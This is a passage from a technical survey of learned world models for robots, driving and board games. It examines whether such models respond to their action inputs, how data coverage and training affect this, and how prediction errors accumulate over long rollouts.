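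Other regularities could narrow the gap. On a uniform table, away from the edges, moving and rotating the agent, the block and the push together should not change how the block responds. The response therefore depends only on the agent's position and the push relative to the block, which can be described with four numbers instead of seven. A network that uses table coordinates has to learn this from the data, but a designer could build it in.

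### Larger models and real robots

Each of AnyGoal's models learned one simulated task from goal-directed episodes, so the results do not show how a model trained on thousands of tasks would perform. Other tasks might supply the missing combinations. For example, pushing a block away from a target is rare in Push-T but common in a dataset that also includes clearing a table.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, provide some evidence on larger models. They tested six video models that were pretrained on other robot data and then trained on expert demonstrations of the test tasks. They used 1,750 action sequences across 50 simulated tasks and ran each sequence in the simulator to get the true outcome. Some tests applied an expert's actions from a different starting state, as in an action transplant. Others altered the expert's actions, used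 a learned policy's actions, or drew from the wider range of feasible actions.

All six models did worse on these sequences than on the expert's own. The error in the arm's path, a combined measure of position and rotation, rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, and the share of visibly broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Prior training on other robots therefore did not remove the problem. It is less clear how much of the problem comes from the combinatorial gap, because Chen and colleagues did not check whether every factor stayed familiar, and some of the feasible actions may themselves have been new.

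Failures would also be harder to explain on a real robot. A simulator guarantees that Push-T and Avoid-T share a transition rule, but real recordings made weeks apart may come from an arm with worn gears or a table with a different surface. A drop in accuracy on a new goal could mean that premise 1 or premise 3 had failed. To find out which, researchers would have to repeat some of the original task in the same session as the new one and check that the model still predicts it correctly.

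Real controllers can also replan more often than AnyGoal's planner did, so AnyGoal's planning scores may overstate how much performance a robot would lose. Replanning would help less if the model's predictions repeatedly failed to account for the action in the same states, because each new plan would start from the same error.

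## Models that ignore the action, and whether more data cures it

Comparing actions doesn't help a planner if the model predicts the same future for all of them. Feng and Ao explained that, in driving, such a model can still have a low prediction error if the operator's next action can be predicted from the history.

Suppose an operator chooses each push almost entirely from the block's position, deviating from the usual push by about 0.05 units. One unit of push moves the block 2 centimetres, so these deviations shift it by about 0.1 centimetres. If random noise shifts it by a further 0.5 centimetres, a model that uses the action correctly has a mean squared error of 0.25. A model that ignores the action and assumes the usual push has an error of 0.25 + 0.1² = 0.26. Ignoring the action raises the training loss by only 4%, but when a planner tries a push one unit harder than usual, the prediction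 is wrong by 2 centimetres.

Most of a camera image also stays the same from one frame to the next, whatever the robot does. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists this visual inertia, repetitive movement and patterns in the behaviour policy's actions as reasons a model can predict well while barely responding to its action input.

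### Targets that already contain the action's effect

Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, found an extreme case in a latent model of a simulated system whose velocity is hidden. The model's dynamics depend on the action a through

H(a) = H₀ + a·H₁

where H₀ and H₁ are learned matrices. H₀ describes how the system changes without any action, and H₁ describes what the action adds. After ordinary training, H₁ was only about 0.03 times as large as H₀, so the action made almost no difference.

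They attribute the problem to the training target, an encoding of the recorded future. This encoding already contains the effect of the recorded action, so the predictor can match it without using the action input. But ignoring the action would raise the loss if similar histories had led to different actions with clearly different results. The explanation therefore requires that the action's effect be small, predictable from the history, or missing from the encoding. The effect can be missing because the encoder is trained at the same time as the predictor.

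Radha and Goktas then replaced the recorded future with a simulator run that started from the same state and followed new random actions. Different actions now led to different targets, and H₁ grew to about the same size as H₀ (ratio 1.00 ± 0.15 over three training runs).

The retrained model predicted the direction of the hidden velocity five steps ahead correctly 77% of the time with the correct actions, 73% with no actions and 64% with wrong ones. Always giving the more common answer would score 53%, so most of the model's advantage came from the history. A standard recurrent network of the same size, trained on the same new targets, gave one answer to all 500 test examples whatever the actions were. The new targets therefore made the action matter in only one of the two architectures. They also require the simulator's state, which recordings of a real robot do not provide.

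### Measuring the response from identical states

Subramanian's simulator forks show how much of a weak response to an action comes from the model. The particles' median movement was less than a thousandth of a pixel, and rounding in the images erased many of the differences, so 41.5% of the one-step image pairs were identical.

To exclude these cases, Subramanian took the pairs whose images differed and kept the third with the largest differences, which left 579 pairs. For each pair, he compared how far changing the action moved the model's prediction with how far it moved the encoding of the true outcome. In squared distance, the prediction's median response was 0.0051 of the true one in one training run and 0.0217 in another, so the prediction moved about 7% and 15% as far as it should have.

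The predictions varied more across the test data than the true encodings did, so the result can't be explained by a predictor whose outputs hardly vary. Correcting for this difference lowered the ratios to 0.0027 and 0.0116. Subramanian also kept the action fixed and shifted the encoded state in a random direction, by the same distance as the true outcome had moved. This changed the prediction 190 and 53 times as much as changing the action had, again in squared distance. The predictor was therefore sensitive to the state but nearly insensitive to the action.

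The simulator's design may have encouraged this. Each command lasts three observations, and the images show velocity as well as position, so an image often shows which push is already under way. Strong damping also halves the velocity between observations, which keeps the effects of actions small. Subramanian suggests retraining with stronger or longer-lasting actions to see how much of the insensitivity remains. His figures compare only the sizes of the responses, so the small response might also be in the wrong direction.

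Ordinary rollout errors did not reveal that models were ignoring the action. Subramanian trained four pairs of models, and the two models in each pair differed only in whether they received the action. After ten steps, the model with the action was more accurate in two pairs and less accurate in the other two.

### The trouble with shuffled actions

A common way to test whether a model ignores the action, without a simulator, is to give it actions from other recordings and measure how much its error against the recorded future rises. When Subramanian did this at the moments when the command changed, the error rose by at most 0.039%, and in one of four training runs it fell slightly.

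A small rise counts against a model only if the actions have visibly different outcomes, and in this simulator many did not. If the operators behaved alike, shuffling can also replace an action with a nearly identical one, which makes the rise even smaller. This result alone therefore doesn't show that the model is the whole problem.

A large rise doesn't prove that the model has learned the action's effect, either, because exaggerated responses also raise the error.

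### Responses that are too large

*Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* compares true and predicted responses for a published latent model, TD-MPC2. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and retrained the dynamics predictor on 100,000 interactions from one of three sources. They tested it on two tasks, pushing a cube (Push) and inserting a peg (Peg). In 50 test runs of each, they changed one action at a time and kept the rest the same, which gave 34,400 comparisons per task.

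The table shows errors five steps into the rollout. A model that ignores the change of action has a sensitivity error of 1, and lower is better.

| Training data | Push: state error | Push: sensitivity error | Peg: state error | Peg: sensitivity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Expert runs with noise added to the actions | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
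| Uniform grid over the workspace | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |

On Peg, the model trained on expert runs did worse than it would have by ignoring the change of action. Scores above 1 usually came from predicted responses that were several times too large, the opposite of what Subramanian found. Adding noise to the expert's actions nearly halved the error on Peg at this horizon. Noise helped less consistently on Push, where the model trained with it was better after three to five steps but worse after one and after ten.

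Part of each score is error from converting the model's encodings into positions. Even an encoding of the true outcome gives a sensitivity error of 0.37 on Push and 0.19 on Peg, so the best scores in the table are closer to the achievable minimum than they look.

The uniform-grid dataset covered the workspace most evenly but produced the worst model. The researchers think 100,000 interactions were too few when spread so thinly. The test runs also came from a trained agent, so they probably stayed near the states an expert visits, which favours the other two datasets.

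### The argument that coverage is the cause

Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that failures like these are mainly a problem of data coverage. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of them. The model follows the design of Dreamer 4, the Minecraft model by Hafner and colleagues.

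They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and describe three types:

- **Perceptual:** the encoder misrepresents the scene before any prediction begins. For example, it may replace the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from training.
- **Action-marginalized:** the predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- **Scene-diverging:** a rollout contains an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

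Three signals from the model help predict these failures without labels. The first is how much a predicted encoding changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction keeps changing while the model refines it over several steps. The third is how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three.

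On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal's correlation with rollout quality had an absolute value of about 0.80. The signals also scored 0.87 to 0.89 at identifying cases where the model ignored the action, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The amount of motion alone scored 0.80.

These results show that the signals can locate errors, but they are weaker evidence that missing data caused those errors. The number of recorded frames for a task scored only 0.60 at predicting ignored actions and 0.53 at predicting diverging scenes. Frame counts are a crude measure of coverage, since a pendulum needs far fewer frames than an arcade game. But nearest-neighbour distance, a more direct measure, also did worse than the model's own signals, at 0.81 and 0.73. Disagreement between random predictions can also be correct if the environment itself is random.

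Better evidence comes from changing how often each task is sampled. Long games dominated the original training. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of all frames, and the 20 smallest supplied 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training while sampling every task equally often. Rollout quality improved by 0.88 decibels, or about 18% less squared pixel error, and the model became more sensitive to shuffled actions. The recordings contained the same combinations of state and action as before, so this gain came from learning the rarer ones better. Equal sampling therefore repaired premise 4 (training) more than premise 3 (coverage).

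### Fifty trajectories from an unseen task

Hansen and Wang also adapted the model to the ten tasks they had left out of training. They collected 50 trajectories per task in several ways and trained a separate copy of the model on each kind of data. The curiosity-driven method simulates possible plans inside the model and carries out the one with the largest encoding error, which steers data collection toward situations the model handles badly.

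The table gives planning scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and the shuffle ratio, which is the one-step error with shuffled actions divided by the one-step error with the recorded actions.

| New data from the unseen tasks | Planning score | Shuffle ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 1.29 |
| Recordings without any action | 0.163 | 1.55 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | 2.00 |
| Curiosity-driven actions | 0.325 | 2.00 |
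| Expert actions | 0.362 | 2.04 |
| Human play | 0.362 | 2.42 |
| All of these together | 0.390 | 2.34 |

Acting at random, without a model, scores 0.118. Curiosity-driven data, which needs no expert, raised the planning score by 0.049, more than half of the 0.086 gained from expert data.

Random actions greatly improved image predictions and made the model as sensitive to shuffled actions as curiosity did, but they made planning worse than it was with no new data. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, the comparison suggests that sensitivity to actions is not enough for good planning. Hansen and Wang point out that random behaviour does not guarantee broad coverage, and that goal-directed plans use only a narrow part of the possible states and actions.

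This makes the coverage thesis harder to apply. If the data have to cover the situations that good plans pass through, a developer must already know something about those plans. Curiosity-driven data collection partly avoids this requirement by focusing on situations where the model appears to be wrong. Even with all the data combined, the score was 0.390. The planner searches only 32 steps ahead, which may account for part of the remaining gap.

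### Other actions from the same states

Simulator forks can also extend coverage by supplying training data. In *OPENWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used them in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. They ran alternative action sequences from states in successful demonstrations and recorded the results, including failures to complete the task.

They then tested models that predict video from the current image, the arm's readings and a planned action sequence, using 160 states with 16 action sequences each. For every prediction, they checked whether it was closer to the outcome of its own action sequence than to the other 15 outcomes.

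| Training data | Squared image error (thousandths) | Correct outcome among 2 | Correct outcome among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 14.35 | 68.3% | 21.1% |
| Branched actions only | 9.40 | 93.6% | 71.3% |
| Both | 9.62 | 91.8% | 67.7% |

Guessing would give 50% and 6%, so the model trained on demonstrations used the action to some extent. Training the same architecture on branched data cut image error by 34.5% and more than tripled the success rate at picking the right outcome among 16. Because the architecture did not change, this is one of the clearest cases of data curing a weak response to the action. However, the test gave the branched data an advantage, because the test outcomes were also branches from similar tasks. The result does not show how well the model would predict the effects of very different actions.

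### Learning from failed grasps

Demonstrations also leave out most failures. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five pretrained video models on simulated grasps, about half of them related to failures, and tracked points on the objects. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than that of a baseline that repeated the first frame, and two models did worse than the baseline. In the paper's examples, the predicted object stayed near its starting position even when the actual object tipped over or slid.

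To fill the gap, they changed the position, angle or timing of successful grasps in a simulator and recorded about 62,000 trajectories. They continued training one of the models, Cosmos3 Nano, on segments of these, nearly half of which came from failures. The average error in an object's position fell from 9.07 to 6.81 pixels. Adding two training objectives that used simulator data on contact regions and surface points lowered it to 6.51. Together, these changes reduced the error by 28.2%, and by 35.0% for objects that had not appeared in this training.

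The change is larger in a direct test of how models respond to actions. Zhao and colleagues took 100 pairs of runs that started from the same image but had different actions, and compared the true difference between each pair's videos with the predicted difference.

| Model | Error in the difference between outcomes (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| Copying the first frame | 6.06 |
| Cosmos3 Nano before the new training | 7.35 |
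| With the new data | 4.34 |
| With the new data and extra objectives | 4.17 |

A baseline that copies the first frame predicts that the actions have no effect. Before the new training, Cosmos3 Nano was less accurate than this baseline, so its responses to the action added more error than they removed. The full method reduced its error by 43.3%, and nearly all of the reduction came from the data.

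Not all of this benefit came from failures. The original model had not been trained on this simulator, so any recordings from it could help the model adapt. Adding only recordings of successful holding already reduced the object error to 7.70 pixels. Replacing half of those recordings with failed contacts in which the gripper had closed reduced it further to 7.06, but slightly raised the error on successful holding. The replacement added examples of objects sliding and tipping, but left fewer examples of a held object staying in place.

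Another model, DreamDojo, predicted the gripper better after training on the same recordings, but its object error rose from 9.57 to 11.81 pixels. The simulated data also improved Cosmos3 Nano's image predictions on real robot videos, though Zhao and colleagues tested the response to alternative actions only in simulation.

### Building in what engineers already know

A developer can also restrict the model so that it has less to learn from data. Each recorded driving scene shows only one path, and nobody can record all the others. But if the car turns left, geometry alone determines where the parked cars and buildings will appear.

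Bae and Kim built this geometry into a model called ReCast. For each place in a future scene, the network uses the planned path to compute where that place was in the earlier scenes and searches there for information. It still has to learn how other vehicles move and what will come into view. Bae and Kim compared ReCast with I²-World, a strong earlier model without this alignment, and with a baseline that only shifts the last observed scene to fit the planned path.

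The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true objects, where 100 is perfect. They are best compared within a column, because the recorded-path test averages over different moments.

| Method | Recorded path | Common alternative | Rare alternative | Outside the usual range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I²-World | 39.73 | 34.79 | 32.20 | 23.14 |
| ReCast | 37.44 | 37.79 | 34.64 | 31.13 |
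| Shifting the last scene | 33.75 | 36.24 | 35.58 | 35.85 |

A developer who tested only the recorded paths would have chosen I²-World, which was worse on all three kinds of alternative path. I²-World did respond to the path, since every learned model became less accurate when Bae and Kim swapped the planned paths for others. But it did not fully adjust the scene when the path was unusual.

Adding the alignment to an otherwise similar version of ReCast raised its score on the most unusual paths from 9.15 to 30.20. It also more than doubled the score on recorded paths, so the version without it was weak in general. The alignment might add less to a model that is already strong.

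The success of simple shifting also calls for some caution, because Bae and Kim made the true outcomes for alternative paths by shifting recorded scenes. The test therefore favors the geometry built into both ReCast and the baseline. The baseline predicts nothing in areas outside the earlier scenes. In those areas, ReCast scored 6.88 on the most unusual paths and I²-World scored 5.69.

### Changing what the model can use

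Structure can also mean withholding information that makes a shortcut possible. Yu and colleagues trained inverse models, which receive a video of the desired movement and infer the actions that would produce it. A *local-context* model received only the video, the current image and the arm's readings, while a *full-context* model also received the task instruction and earlier history.

They kept the inverse models fixed and paired them with video predictors adapted to four new tasks. The table gives the average success rates.

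| Training data | Full context | Local context |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 44.5% | 21.5% |
| Demonstrations and branched actions | 47.0% | 84.0% |

The additional data hardly helped the full-context model, and the restriction alone made things worse. Only the combination worked well, probably because the instruction and history often reveal which action the demonstrator chose, so a model that receives them has less need to learn how movements and actions correspond. These models predict actions instead of outcomes, but a world model takes much the same shortcut when it infers the future from the operator's habits.

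A different training objective can also help, without new recordings. Wang and colleagues held a recorded state and outcome fixed and searched for nearby actions that gave a lower prediction error than the recorded action. When they ran such actions in the simulator, the true outcome was further from the recorded one. A planner given the recorded outcome as its goal would therefore have ranked the wrong action above the recorded one.

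Their method adds a penalty during training:

penalty = max(0, average[E(a) − E(a′)])

Here E is the prediction error for the recorded outcome, a is the recorded action, and a′ is a nearby alternative found with one gradient step. The penalty is positive only if the alternatives give a lower average error than the recorded actions.

Planning success rose in every environment. The small latent model of Maes and colleagues improved from 67% to 72% on a reaching task and from 81% to 83% on pushing a block. The Sensorimotor World Model improved from 82% to 96% on a strict version of the two-room task. Wang and colleagues repeated the planning with five random seeds but used one trained copy of each model, so some of the smaller gains could reflect luck in training. The penalty also provides no information about actions far from the recorded ones.

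### How much coverage a model needs

These results support Hansen and Wang's view that better data can fix much of the problem, but not the stronger claim that coverage is all that matters. Wang and colleagues improved planning without adding any data, and the branched recordings of Yu and colleagues gave little help to a model that could rely on the history.

Varied data can help without full coverage, which Nam and colleagues' results already suggested was impractical. Robot commands are continuous, so a limited set of action sequences from each state leaves almost all possible sequences untried. Yu and colleagues' model still predicted new branches from new states much better than before. It seems to have needed enough variation in the action, from similar states, to separate the action's effect from the demonstrator's habits. The network could then generalise to nearby actions.

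The right remedy depends on how well engineers know the rule. They can write down exactly how a parked car's position in the image changes when the camera moves, so learning this from recordings wastes data. Nobody has an equally simple and reliable rule for how a half-gripped bottle slips, so a model has to learn most of that from examples of slipping.

On a real robot, trying several actions from exactly the same state is rarely possible. It is easier to add a little noise to the actions, which requires no resets, or to record the many failed attempts that happen anyway. Yu and colleagues' training method could use these recordings because it needs only the action and what followed, whether or not the task succeeded. So far they have tested it only with simulated branches. Hansen and Wang also leave open whether their findings extend to real robots and to models with billions of parameters.

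## Equivalent histories and accumulated error

A recombined rollout can fail even if every episode obeys the same rule and the recordings cover it well. In that case, premise 4 is false because the network has not learned the rule accurately enough. It may predict different futures from two histories that end in the same state, or its small errors may grow over the rollout.

### Two routes to the same corner

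Suppose a small town has a North Street and a South Street, crossed by Avenues 1 to 4 from west to east. A taxi starts at the southwest corner. Driving one block east and then one block north takes it to North Street and Avenue 2, and so does driving north and then east. The taxi can make the same turns from there whichever way it came, so the two histories are *equivalent*, meaning that any continuation legal after one is legal after the other.

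The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, connects equivalent histories to states. If the legal histories fall into a finite number of groups, each containing histories equivalent to one another, the smallest machine that accepts exactly those histories has one state per group. This town has eight groups, one for each intersection. Someone who knew every legal sequence of turns could therefore work out the intersections without a map.

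The theorem also implies that for any two different states, some continuation is legal from one and not from the other, though the shortest such continuation may be long. On North Street, a taxi can turn east, west or south at both Avenue 2 and Avenue 3, but driving east twice is legal only from Avenue 2, because from Avenue 3 it runs off the map. A model that confused these two corners would still predict the legal next turns correctly and would go wrong only at the second turn.

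Hutter's condition for a shared rule was that histories the model cannot distinguish must have the same future. The requirement here is instead that the model make the same predictions for histories with the same future, even if those histories look different.

### The taxi experiment

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how little next-step accuracy can reveal. In the paper's simplified Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

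They therefore propose two tests with longer continuations. The *compression* test takes two histories that end in the same state, generates 30 continuations from one, and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%, and the pair fails if any continuation is rejected. This is a kind of splice, with the advantage that the true map is known.

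The *distinction* test compares histories that end in different states. Its precision is the share of predicted differences that are real, and its recall is the share of real differences that the model detects.

The transformers learned from routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each model received the origin, the destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. The three training sets contained shortest paths, shortest paths computed with randomly altered street lengths, and 91 million random walks.

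| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three models predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. A simple classifier, or *probe*, could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the models' internal activity in at least 91% of cases. The random-walk model's compression score was 1.00 with single-turn continuations but 0.50 with longer ones.

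Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The destination always remained reachable. The table shows the share of routes that stayed valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
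| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-path models' training data had hardly any examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn, so premise 3 explains much of their collapse. The random-walk model was trained on many varied routes, so its errors are better evidence about premise 4. There was a similar contrast in Othello, where a model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98.

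These models predict the next action, whereas a world model predicts the result of an action. The corresponding test would give a world model two equivalent histories, each followed by the same actions, and compare the predicted outcomes.

### Results from newer models

Longer training seems to help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one. A standard transformer scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes stayed valid with 75% detours. Their method adds a small network that predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next turn, which encourages the transformer to summarise the history in a form it can update step by step. This method raised the two results to 0.71 and 95%.

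The two measures do not always rise and fall together. A model trained with another method in the same comparison scored only 0.32 on compression, but 87% of its routes were still valid after the detours.

Improving the training objective for models trained on shortest paths made much less difference than training on random walks had. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict several turns ahead and to match its own later internal states. Compression rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of valid routes with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%.

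In chess, training on more games made models more reliable against random opponents but barely helped against opponents that deliberately sought errors. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested 24 models against opponents that made only legal moves, and every model made at least one illegal move. A random opponent provoked an illegal reply from a standard model in 95% of games when the model had trained on 500,000 random games, and in 67% when it had trained on ten million. An opponent that always chose the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply succeeded in 99.6% and 97.2% of games, respectively.

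Large language models can also fail to recover a state from a long history. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots, with questions about the current contents. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's misses came from responses that hit the length limit. Given a summary of the resulting state instead of the log, both models answered all 40 correctly. The correct answers were the same in both cases, so the difficulty lay in working out the state from the log.

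Models may also group states by what can happen next. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained sequence models on small new tasks and examined how they generalised. Othello models tended to treat different boards alike when they had the same legal next moves, which is the same confusion as between Avenues 2 and 3.

### A correct map and a failed test

The random-walk taxi model can fail the compression test on two equivalent histories even when it has placed them at the same point on its internal map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, including 94 that failed the test. In all 146, the model's internal activity identified the correct intersection for both routes.

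A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Balogh and Jelasity found that most of their chess models did not use the board positions that probes detected. Beckmann and colleagues therefore changed the taxi's encoded position and checked the model's next turn. At 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in more than half of the trials.

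The failures arose later in the ride. Moving the destination further away while keeping the two routes fixed, which lengthened the continuations, reduced compression from 0.983 to 0.167. The internal signal for the current position was weaker in long rides that were still far from their destination, and signals for other intersections could then interfere with it. Such situations made up only 0.1% of the training data. Strengthening the correct signal throughout the ride raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691.

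Scores fall with length partly because the test requires every step of every continuation to pass. If each step independently had a 99.9% chance of passing, thirty continuations of 10 steps would all pass 74% of the time, but thirty of 50 steps would all pass only 22% of the time. The model also made more illegal moves when the destination was further away, so the strict pass mark explains only part of the fall. In either case, a failed compression test does not show that the model confused the two histories at the point where they met.

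### How a small error grows

Length matters even more when a model receives its own predictions as input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an early bound on how far such a rollout can drift under a fixed sequence of actions. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a simple version of the bound for deterministic rules.

Let f be the true rule and f̂ the learned one. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most ε, and that one step of the true rule makes the distance between two states at most L times as large. Write eₖ for the distance between the predicted state ẑₖ and the true state zₖ after k steps. Then

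eₖ₊₁ = ‖f̂(ẑₖ, aₖ) − f(zₖ, aₖ)‖

≤ ‖f̂(ẑₖ, aₖ) − f(ẑₖ, aₖ)‖ + ‖f(ẑₖ, aₖ) − f(zₖ, aₖ)‖

≤ ε + L·eₖ

Each step adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies the old error by at most L. The rollout starts from the true state, so e₀ = 0, and after H steps

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply εH. The table gives the bound for a one-step error of 0.01.

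| Steps | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 73.4 |

When L = 0.8, old errors shrink, just as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it started. A block that moves 2 centimetres per push from any position has L = 1, so an error in its position stays the same size. A pole balanced on its end has L above 1, because a small difference in its tilt soon becomes a large one.

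Contact can be worse. If an arm just touches a block in one run and just misses it in another, a tiny difference in the arm's position can produce a large difference in the block's, so no moderate value of L holds for that step.

These figures are upper limits. With L = 1, twenty errors of 0.01 add up to 0.2 only if they all point the same way. If their directions are random, the total is typically about 0.045.

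The bound can also give false reassurance if ε is estimated from training loss, because ε has to hold at every state the rollout visits, including predicted states that never occurred in training. *SkyJEPA* (2026), on models for controlling quadrotor drones, describes how earlier errors shift the state from which each prediction starts. Suppose the average error on recorded states is 0.01, but after ten steps the predicted image shows a block slightly embedded in the table. No recording contains such an image, so the model's next error could be far larger than 0.01.

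Drift also affects rollouts under recorded actions. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replays 100 recorded actions through several models on six simulated robot tasks. A model in the style of LeWorldModel began to deviate substantially around step 50 in several tasks. By step 100, its predictions were severely corrupted in all three tasks from one of the two test suites.

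Rollouts can stay accurate for longer in simple, well-structured environments. *From Word to World* (2025) trains language models to simulate text-based environments and checks whether action sequences that work in the simulation also work in the real environment. Consistency ratios were 91% to 96% in three structured environments, but the simulations tended to drift in open-ended ones. Consistency also depended on how closely the agent's behaviour matched the training data, so some of the drift came from unfamiliar actions. Giving the model real observations during rollouts substantially reduced the error.

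### Drift in worlds that never change

Fixed, deterministic worlds let researchers study drift without any change in the transition rule. *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used two mazes and a Minecraft map whose layouts never changed. In each world, a starting point and a list of actions determined exactly one correct sequence of first-person images. The recordings came from 5,000 trajectories per world, with some randomness in the routes to improve coverage.

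Three video-generating models with a standard image encoder quickly accumulated errors over 63 steps, measured by comparing predicted and true images. An "oracle" model had the same architecture as the image-based model it was compared with, but used the agent's true position and direction instead of encoded images. Its error stayed close to zero throughout. The network could therefore learn the rule accurately enough for long rollouts, and neither a changing rule nor random events could explain the other models' drift.

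In longer rollouts, an image-based model often jumped between places that looked alike. It could produce thousands of consecutive images of a wall of one colour, even though the actions should have taken the agent elsewhere. When Xia and colleagues grouped the model's encodings by similarity, views from distant parts of the maze fell into the same group. The model failed to distinguish states with different futures, which probably caused much of the drift.

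Their remedy trains the encoder to pull together the encodings of images from the same stretch of a trajectory and push apart those from different trajectories. This lowered the error in reading the agent's position and direction from the encodings by 41% to 62%. Rollout error also grew more slowly with all three video models, but a large gap to the oracle remained.

Xia and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how the encoder arranges states, not the dynamics model. Their comparison does not fully separate this effect from that of missing information. The oracle receives the agent's position in the maze, whereas an image shows only the nearby walls, and two corridors can look identical. Part of the oracle's advantage may therefore come from the position information, which even a perfectly arranged encoding of one image could not provide. The experiment still shows that long rollouts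 can go badly wrong in a world with a single unchanging rule.

### Comparing rollouts of equal length

Since recorded rollouts drift too, a large error after 20 recombined steps does not by itself count against recombination. A fair test needs a recorded rollout of the same length from the same start. A simulator fork supplies the true outcomes of the recorded and the substitute actions, and the model predicts both. The quantity of interest is the *excess error*:

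excess(H) = recombined error after H steps − recorded error after H steps

If the block's predicted position is off by 7 centimetres in the recombined rollout and 5 centimetres in the recorded one, the excess error is 2 centimetres, because the other 5 occur even without recombination.

Calculating the excess at every step helps identify its cause. An excess at the first step suggests that the model mispredicts the effect of the substitute action. It cannot be accumulated error, because both rollouts began from the same real history. An excess that starts near zero and grows could come from accumulated error or from unfamiliar states that the substitute actions reach later.

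The tester can separate these possibilities by giving the model the true observations from each fork at every step, so that errors cannot accumulate. If the one-step errors are then equally small on both paths, the excess error came from accumulation. If they are larger on the recombined path, the model is less accurate there even without accumulated error.

Some action sequences are simply harder to predict than others. Long pushes, for example, leave more room for error than short ones. The tester can balance this by swapping the actions of two episodes, so that each start and each action sequence appears once in a recorded rollout and once in a recombined one:

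| | Actions from episode 1 | Actions from episode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Start of episode 1** | 4 cm (recorded) | 9 cm (recombined) |
| **Start of episode 2** | 5 cm (recombined) | 6 cm (recorded) |

In this invented example, the average error is 5 centimetres for the recorded rollouts and 7 centimetres for the recombined ones. The outcomes of episode 2's actions are harder to predict from both starts, but each average includes those actions once, so they do not explain the 2-centimetre difference.

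Swapping does not remove difficulty that arises only from a new pairing. Suppose the actions from episode 2 make the arm hit a block when they start from the initial state of episode 1, but not from their own. By the bound above, a one-step error of 0.01 could then grow to 1.87 in 20 steps with L = 1.2, compared with 0.2 in free motion with L = 1. The excess could be as large as 1.67 even though the model is equally accurate at every step. To check for this, the tester can shift the simulator's starting state slightly, run the same actions again and measure how quickly the two true outcomes separate. If they separate much faster under the recombined actions, some of the excess comes from the environment's sensitivity.

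The excess also combines several causes that earlier controls were designed to separate, such as missing combinations of state and action. Confounding can add to it when the recorded actions contain information about a hidden load, because the model then predicts the recorded rollout more accurately than it would predict a rollout under a planner's actions.

An excess of zero does not prove that the episodes share a rule, either. The memoryless cart model, for example, had the same 5-metre error under recorded and transplanted pushes. Image errors can also hide a difference, because once both rollouts show the wrong part of a maze, their errors may be about equal however far each has strayed. The comparison is therefore most informative at lengths where the recorded rollout is still accurate.
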